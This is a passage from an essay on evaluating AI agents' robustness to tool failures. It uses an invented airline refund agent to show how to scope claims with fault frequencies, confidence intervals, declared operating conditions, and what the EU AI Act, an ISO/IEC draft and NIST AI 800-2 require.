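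A claim about a distribution of faults needs a source for each fault's frequency. If a tester injects timeouts into 20% of calls without evidence that an airline's calls time out that often, there is no reason to think the resulting average applies to that airline. If the frequencies are guesses, it is safer to publish only the separate result for each fault.

A tester can try every change in a small set, such as the 40 documented error codes that the airline's booking software may have. But a language agent can pass a test by luck, so ten successes in ten runs with one error code are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. A guarantee in the surrounding software, like the block on basic-fare refunds, can support a stronger claim than testing. If the payment system rejects any second refund on the same booking, the agent can't refund it twice under any perturbation.

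To claim robustness in deployment, the airline would need to compare test results with service records, as described earlier, and decide what success rate is good enough. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable if it acts alone.

Suppose the airline's developer announces: "Our agent is robust to real-world tool failures." The (invented) test behind this sentence used 100 cancellation and refund tasks, with five clean and five perturbed runs of each. A claim that it supports would be:

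> On 100 cancellation and refund tasks, the agent succeeded in 91% of runs when every tool worked. It succeeded in 84% when one call per task returned a timeout, server error or rate-limit error and then worked on the next attempt. The 95% interval for the drop is 3 to 11 points. We chose these errors from bug reports and have not measured how often they occur. None of them followed a completed action, lasted for the whole task or returned wrong data.

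The longer claim is less impressive but much more useful. An airline that finds such errors in 3% of its conversations can estimate that they lower its overall success rate by about 0.2 percentage points, while one whose main problem is outdated booking records can see that the test didn't cover that problem. The longer claim is also easier to refute, because another team can repeat the test and check the result.

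A claim that one agent is more robust than another needs to specify the perturbation, metric and harness, because changing any of these can reverse the ranking. Rabanser and colleagues used a single harness for each benchmark and acknowledge that other harnesses could produce qualitatively different results.

### Declaring the operating conditions

Developers of automated vehicles already limit their claims by declaring an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive itself. It might cover motorways in daylight and light rain, but not snow. The declaration gives testers a list of conditions to cover. It also lets them distinguish a failure in light rain, which contradicts the developer's claim, from one in snow, where the vehicle should have handed over control or stopped.

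ISO/IEC (2025) take a similar approach in a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks. The developer should first specify the perturbations that the system should withstand, based on its intended domain of use, and should describe and justify their type, variability and intensity. One way to find them is to break the domain into parts, such as the weather, lighting and road conditions that an autonomous vehicle may meet. Another is to collect failures from real use and add kinds of perturbation that nobody had anticipated. The draft requires testing each perturbation separately where possible, then testing meaningful combinations.

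It also separates robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. For a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany, background voices and a cheap microphone are inside the domain, while Austrian German is outside. Testing it on Austrian speakers gives users useful information but doesn't imply that it should work for those speakers. Overall performance may also change if the proportions of speakers differ from what the developer expected, for example if 80% are men instead of half, even though every voice is of a familiar kind.

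The airline could declare that its agent handles changes and cancellations of single bookings, in English, when the reservation system has at most brief errors. The test should measure whether the agent completes tasks within these limits, and whether it recognises problems outside them, such as a long outage, and passes the customer to a person.

This approach has two weaknesses. First, a developer can draw the domain narrowly enough to exclude everything the agent does badly, so customers need to see the limits as well as the score. Second, the limits only help if someone can tell when the agent has crossed them. Software can detect a long outage, but an outdated booking record looks like a current one. An airline also can't keep dishonest passengers away by leaving them out of its declaration. The test has to include any condition that the agent can't detect and the airline can't prevent.

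### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, especially those caused by interaction with people or other systems. It also requires these systems to be protected against outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses, including through adversarial examples. An agent that handles airline refunds would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants could. The article doesn't specify which faults to inject, how often to inject them or how much loss is acceptable.

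The ISO/IEC draft leaves the same choices to the developer but requires reasons for them. The developer must set and justify thresholds, usually before testing begins. After deployment, someone must regularly collect data that represents real use and check the system against the same thresholds. The draft contains no standard set of perturbations, which is reasonable for a document that covers systems from speech recognition to driving. As a result, two companies could both follow the method and publish robustness scores that can't be compared.

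The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on how evaluators run and report tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 2026 on a draft called AI 800-2. The draft calls for confidence intervals or standard errors, and for claims that don't generalise beyond the evidence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's definition of robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances", but this definition doesn't specify which circumstances. The draft also warns that ordinary statistical analysis may miss variation caused by prompt format or task conditions.

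In their comment, the Princeton researchers asked NIST to add recommendations for repeated runs, reworded requests, altered data formats and injected faults. They also wanted evaluators to state whether a person will check the agent's work. These additions would make reports more informative, but evaluators would still choose how often to inject faults and how severe to make them.

Later documents haven't settled those choices either. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft that helps organisations build their own tests, including tests of agents, instead of using one fixed test. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluators, leaves problems specific to agent evaluation out of its best-practice guide. It refers readers to AI 800-2, to a protocol by the evaluation group METR, and to the study by Rabanser and colleagues. An evaluator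 who copies that study's fault rate of 0.2 should also check the retry code, or the agent will encounter only about a tenth of the faults that the setting implies.
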